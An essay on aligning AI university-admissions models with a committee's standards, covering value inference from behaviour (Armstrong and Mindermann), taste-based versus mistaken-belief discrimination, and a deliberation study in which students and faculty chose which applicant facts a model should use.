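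A professor's vote to admit an applicant is usually a judgment that the applicant meets the department's standard, not a personal preference, and that judgment can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this view, an old vote is evidence of what the standard was, and the department can set the vote aside if it finds that the professor misapplied the standard.

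Applicants and the public have a stake too. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with society's at large. The St George's program was directly aligned, since it closely matched its selection panel, but it broke the law. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that following human intentions is the wrong kind of justification for how a system behaves, and that alignment should mean treating people's claims fairly. If a rejected applicant asks why, the university should give her a better reason than the model's agreement with the committee.

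One argument for copying past decisions is that universities already answer to courts and governing boards, which limit the faculty's choices, so applicants should take their claims there and not to a software developer. This is a good reason not to let the developer settle such claims alone, but it is less reassuring for applicants. A court acts only when somebody brings a case and can prove it, and at St George's that took years and a good deal of luck.

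Copying the committee's decisions doesn't keep out the developer's values either, because someone has to choose which years to include and whether to keep the decisions of a reader whom the department later removed for prejudice. Gabriel makes this point about every method of learning values from examples, since someone must still decide whom the system should learn from. The developer can let the faculty make those choices, but could also let them decide on the 5 points for rural colleges. The model's authority depends on whether the faculty approved its rules, and they can approve a corrected model just as easily as one that copies past decisions.

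### Why decisions alone can't show what a committee wants

A developer might try to avoid copying the committee's mistakes by inferring from its decisions what it was trying to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions, however many decisions the developer has.

They describe a person's behaviour with two unknowns. The reward $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in each situation:

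$$p(R)=\pi$$

A developer can observe only $\pi$. For any reward at all, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no reward. At least three odd explanations fit every committee perfectly:

- The committee wants nothing in particular and would make these decisions whatever it wanted.
- It wants exactly what it decided and never makes a mistake.
- It wants the opposite of everything it decided and gets every case wrong.

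The last explanation is an example of a general trick. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so any explanation that fits can be turned into one that fits equally well and in which the committee wants the reverse. More files won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

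Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help either. The odd explanations are among the shortest because they require little besides the decisions, while a realistic explanation has to specify which biases the committee has and how strong each one is. Reversing both the committee's goals and how it acts on them adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't even rule out that the committee wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

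This part of the argument is less secure than the basic proof. It depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are long is a conjecture supported by examples. The basic proof alone is still a problem for admissions models. A department can estimate the noise in its committee's scores by having people read the same files twice, but no number of readings will separate the committee's justified policy from its systematic bias, because both affect every reading in the same way. The department can separate them only if someone says what the committee was supposed to be doing.

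Armstrong and Mindermann call such a statement a normative assumption, and they don't think their result is a reason to despair. People judge each other's aims and errors every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions already. They would all reject the explanation that a committee was trying to admit the worst applicants and failed every time, but it is harder to choose when two sensible explanations fit.

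### Two reasons to favour an elite college

Suppose a department scores each applicant by adding two numbers. One is the chance, in percent, that readers think the applicant has of finishing the degree. The other is extra points for anything else the department values. In fact, applicants with the same grades and letters finish at the same rate, 70 percent, whether they come from an elite college or another one. Here are three committees that the department might have had:

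| Committee | Believed finishing rate, elite / other | Extra points for prestige | Advantage for elite graduates | Advantage after learning the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes prestige | 70 / 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Has a mistaken belief | 80 / 70 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Some of each | 75 / 70 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

All three committees rank every pool of applicants in the same order, so models fitted to their decisions would be identical. Each model would keep giving elite graduates 10 points. The first committee wants this, but the second would be dismayed, because it only wanted people who would finish.

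Economists call the first committee's behaviour taste-based discrimination and the second's statistical discrimination, here based on an inaccurate belief. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 percent of papers on discrimination considered inaccurate beliefs. A researcher who ignores them will mistake the second committee for the first, as Bohren and colleagues show in both theory and an experiment. They also define an "isodiscrimination curve", which is the set of all combinations of preferences and beliefs that lead to the same amount of discrimination. In the example, it is the line

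$$d+v=10$$

where $d$ is the believed gap in finishing rates and $v$ is the points for prestige. The decisions show that the committee is somewhere on this line but not where.

The three committees admit the same people, so their students do equally well, and later results alone can't distinguish the committees. The department needs evidence about what its readers believe. Before readers score an applicant, the department could ask them to estimate the applicant's chance of finishing, then compare the estimates with what happened. If readers give elite graduates an 80 percent chance and other applicants with similar files 70 percent, the belief accounts for the whole advantage. The comparison with results is subject to the selective labels problem, but admitting a few borderline applicants at random, as King and colleagues proposed, would help.

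The department could also tell readers the true rates and see whether the advantage disappears from their next scores. Or it could look at applicants who have since completed a demanding master's degree. If readers care only about finishing, the undergraduate college should matter less for these applicants, because the master's degree is better evidence of ability, but the college could matter just as much to readers who value prestige itself.

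These tests are imperfect because readers who like prestige may say instead that elite graduates are more likely to finish, which sounds better. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with details as trivial as the order of the questions. So the department still needs a normative assumption. Most people would accept, for instance, that what readers say after seeing the evidence is closer to what they want than what they did late at night with forty files left. If the tests do reveal a taste for prestige, the department must also decide whether prestige is a good reason to admit anyone.

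### Sixteen people and 2,207 old applications

Another way to learn what people think of past decisions is to show them a model of those decisions and let them argue about it. In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) did this for a master's programme at a public US university. They recruited nine current students and seven faculty members, most of whom had served on an admissions committee. They held four online sessions of two to two and a half hours, with three to five people in each. Faculty and students met separately, partly because some students might take a faculty participant's course.

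The data covered 2,207 people who applied between autumn 2013 and autumn 2019. The researchers turned each application into 18 facts, including grades, test scores, awards and years of work. Privacy rules kept out the essays and recommendation letters. The university doesn't allow admissions decisions to depend on gender or ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues included both so that people could discuss them. They used linear regression, which predicted past decisions with an accuracy of between 75 and 80 percent and was easy to explain. Each session followed roughly the same steps:

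1. Participants looked at the data and at a model that used all 18 facts.
2. Each person chose which facts a model should use, and gave reasons.
3. The group discussed the choices and settled on one list. If they couldn't agree, the majority decided, and the facilitator broke ties.
4. The software trained a model for each person and one for the group.
5. Participants compared the models' weights, errors and results for different groups, then browsed anonymous applicants to see where the models and the committee disagreed.

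The first model surprised the students. All three parts of the GRE had positive weights, each larger than the weight on the ranking of the applicant's undergraduate college. Work experience had a large weight, while research awards had a small negative one. Faculty members were less surprised, and one said the weights showed how much past decisions had relied on the GRE, which the programme no longer used.

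After browsing individual applicants, one faculty member questioned some of the committee's choices. The committee had admitted several people his models would have rejected, who had high quantitative GRE scores but were weaker elsewhere. "Looks like we overvalued the GRE Quant," he said. A student who found two similar disagreements concluded instead that the committee must have read something good in the essays. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the same kind of decision looked like an error to one person and good judgement to another. Nobody in the session could tell who was right without the essays.

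### What they changed and where they disagreed

The table gives the number of people who wanted a model to use some of the facts, worked out from the published percentages.

| Fact about the applicant | Students (of 9) | Faculty (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9 | 7 |
| First in family to get a bachelor's degree | 8 | 7 |
| Grades | 8 | 6 |
| Quantitative GRE score | 6 | 4 |
| Awards in the arts | 7 | 3 |
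| Ranking of undergraduate college | 4 | 6 |
| Already has a master's degree | 1 | 6 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 5 |
| Gender | 1 | 4 |

Most students and most faculty agreed on 13 of the 18 facts and disagreed on the last five in the table. Only 16 people voted, so one or two different volunteers could have changed several of these results. Even so, the results show that a model's design can depend on who votes. If all 16 people had voted together, the model would have used college ranking, as most faculty wanted, but ignored whether applicants already had a master's degree, as most students wanted.

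*Future-Proofing with AI*, an earlier draft of the study, reports that some students changed their minds. In the first session, students were split over gender and ethnicity, though they all wanted fair decisions and a diverse class. After one of them pointed out that the data recorded only two genders and did not represent ethnicity well, the whole group left both out of its model. One student had left out whether applicants were the first in their family to get a degree. She decided she should have included it when she saw from the weights that the group's model didn't penalise applicants for it. Another had valued awards in the abstract but found them irrelevant when she looked at actual applicants.

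Students and faculty disagreed most sharply about errors. Zhang and colleagues called it a false positive when a model admitted someone the committee had rejected. Nearly all the students preferred a model with more false positives, and one said these might correct for bias in the old decisions. Faculty generally wanted fewer. One argued that admitting a student who can't succeed is the more harmful error, and that the university would be responsible. Each side has a point, but they were partly talking about different things, because an applicant the committee rejected would not necessarily have failed. The data did not distinguish rejected applicants who would have failed from those who would have succeeded.

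People also wanted different things from AI, although all of them opposed fully automated decisions. Students suggested using models to help reviewers notice their own biases. Faculty were more interested in saving time, for example with summaries of applications.

Some disagreements did not come out in the group, so silence in such a meeting is poor evidence of agreement. One faculty member said afterwards that she had been hurt when a colleague defended the GRE, because it meant expecting a Blackfeet applicant in rural Montana to do what the professors had done. She also mentioned power differences between participants with more and less experience or seniority. Zhang and colleagues had separated students from faculty to avoid this kind of problem and were surprised to find it among the faculty. The faculty also mostly avoided discussing ethnicity in the group, though five of the seven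 had privately chosen to include it.

### Is this a better route to alignment?

In the sessions, people gave their reasons, which an archive can't provide. A department that knows its members regret relying on the GRE has learned about their informed preferences as well as their revealed ones. It also has some of the evidence it needs to separate tastes from mistaken beliefs, because members have to explain why they want the model to use a fact.

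However, the models didn't fully reflect what participants wanted. Participants could choose which facts the model used, but the software still set the weights by fitting the old decisions. Several people asked to set weights themselves, or to add rules such as counting one fact more when another was low, but the tool didn't allow either. The group's model could therefore still copy the old committee's biases, including through proxies for the facts the group had dropped.

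It is also unclear how much the models contributed. No group debated admissions without them, and a good discussion of the written criteria might have changed as many minds. Zhang and colleagues looked into measuring whether the tool improved decisions, but the school didn't collect job details for its graduates and had no later results for people it had rejected. A change of mind also isn't always an improvement. One student's argument persuaded everyone in that first session, so a session without that student might have ended with a different model.

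A department could fix the main weakness by using the discussion to produce new labels. Members would first agree on their criteria, perhaps after looking at a model of their old decisions. Two of them would then independently reread a sample of old files, including the letters and essays, without seeing the original decisions. They would discuss the files on which they differed. A model trained on the results would follow the committee's present judgement. At 20 minutes a file, the time a full review took at Texas, two readers would need about 200 hours in total to reread 300 files. That is a lot for a small programme, but a department that expects to use a model for years could justify it. The remaining disagreements would also show where the department has no settled view for a model to follow.

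This would align the model with what the faculty want after reflection. It would not guarantee that they want something fair.

### Whose judgement should count

Every participant in the study was either a professor or a student whom the programme had admitted, so all of them had benefited from an admissions decision. This seems to have affected their views. One faculty member favoured the GRE because she believed a high score had got her into graduate school despite low grades. A student whose grades had suffered because she worked several jobs supported it for much the same reason. People whom the GRE kept out might have described different experiences, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that later studies include rejected applicants and people who plan to apply.

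Gabriel discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls that is meant to remove this kind of partiality. People choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in society. For admissions, they would choose the rules without knowing whether they would be a professor, a successful applicant or a rejected one. Real people can't forget who they are, but professors, successful applicants and rejected applicants can at least meet and hear from each other.

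Collecting more opinions won't settle a moral disagreement. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that neither crowdsourcing nor training on human ratings makes an AI system's output legitimate when people reasonably disagree. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes ways to take part in decisions, from watching or stating a preference to negotiating. A department that surveys rejected applicants gives them much less influence than one that lets them question its criteria in person.

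Giving everyone an equal vote would not be sensible either. Applicants have an interest in easier admission, and students don't have to supervise the people admitted. The faculty are best placed to judge whether someone is ready for the work, so they should probably have the final say on academic standards. Applicants, including rejected ones, are more likely to notice what the criteria miss, such as a job that left no time for research. They should be able to challenge the criteria and get a reasoned reply, but not vote on individual files.

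The public also has a claim, though its size depends on the programme. Tang and colleagues ask whether fairness in admissions concerns only a school and its applicants or also the community its decisions affect. At a medical school, future patients have a strong interest in who becomes a doctor. Elected governments and courts represent that interest, if imperfectly, by setting limits that a department can't override. In the study, nine of the 16 participants wanted a model to use ethnicity, but the university could not have used such a model in admissions.
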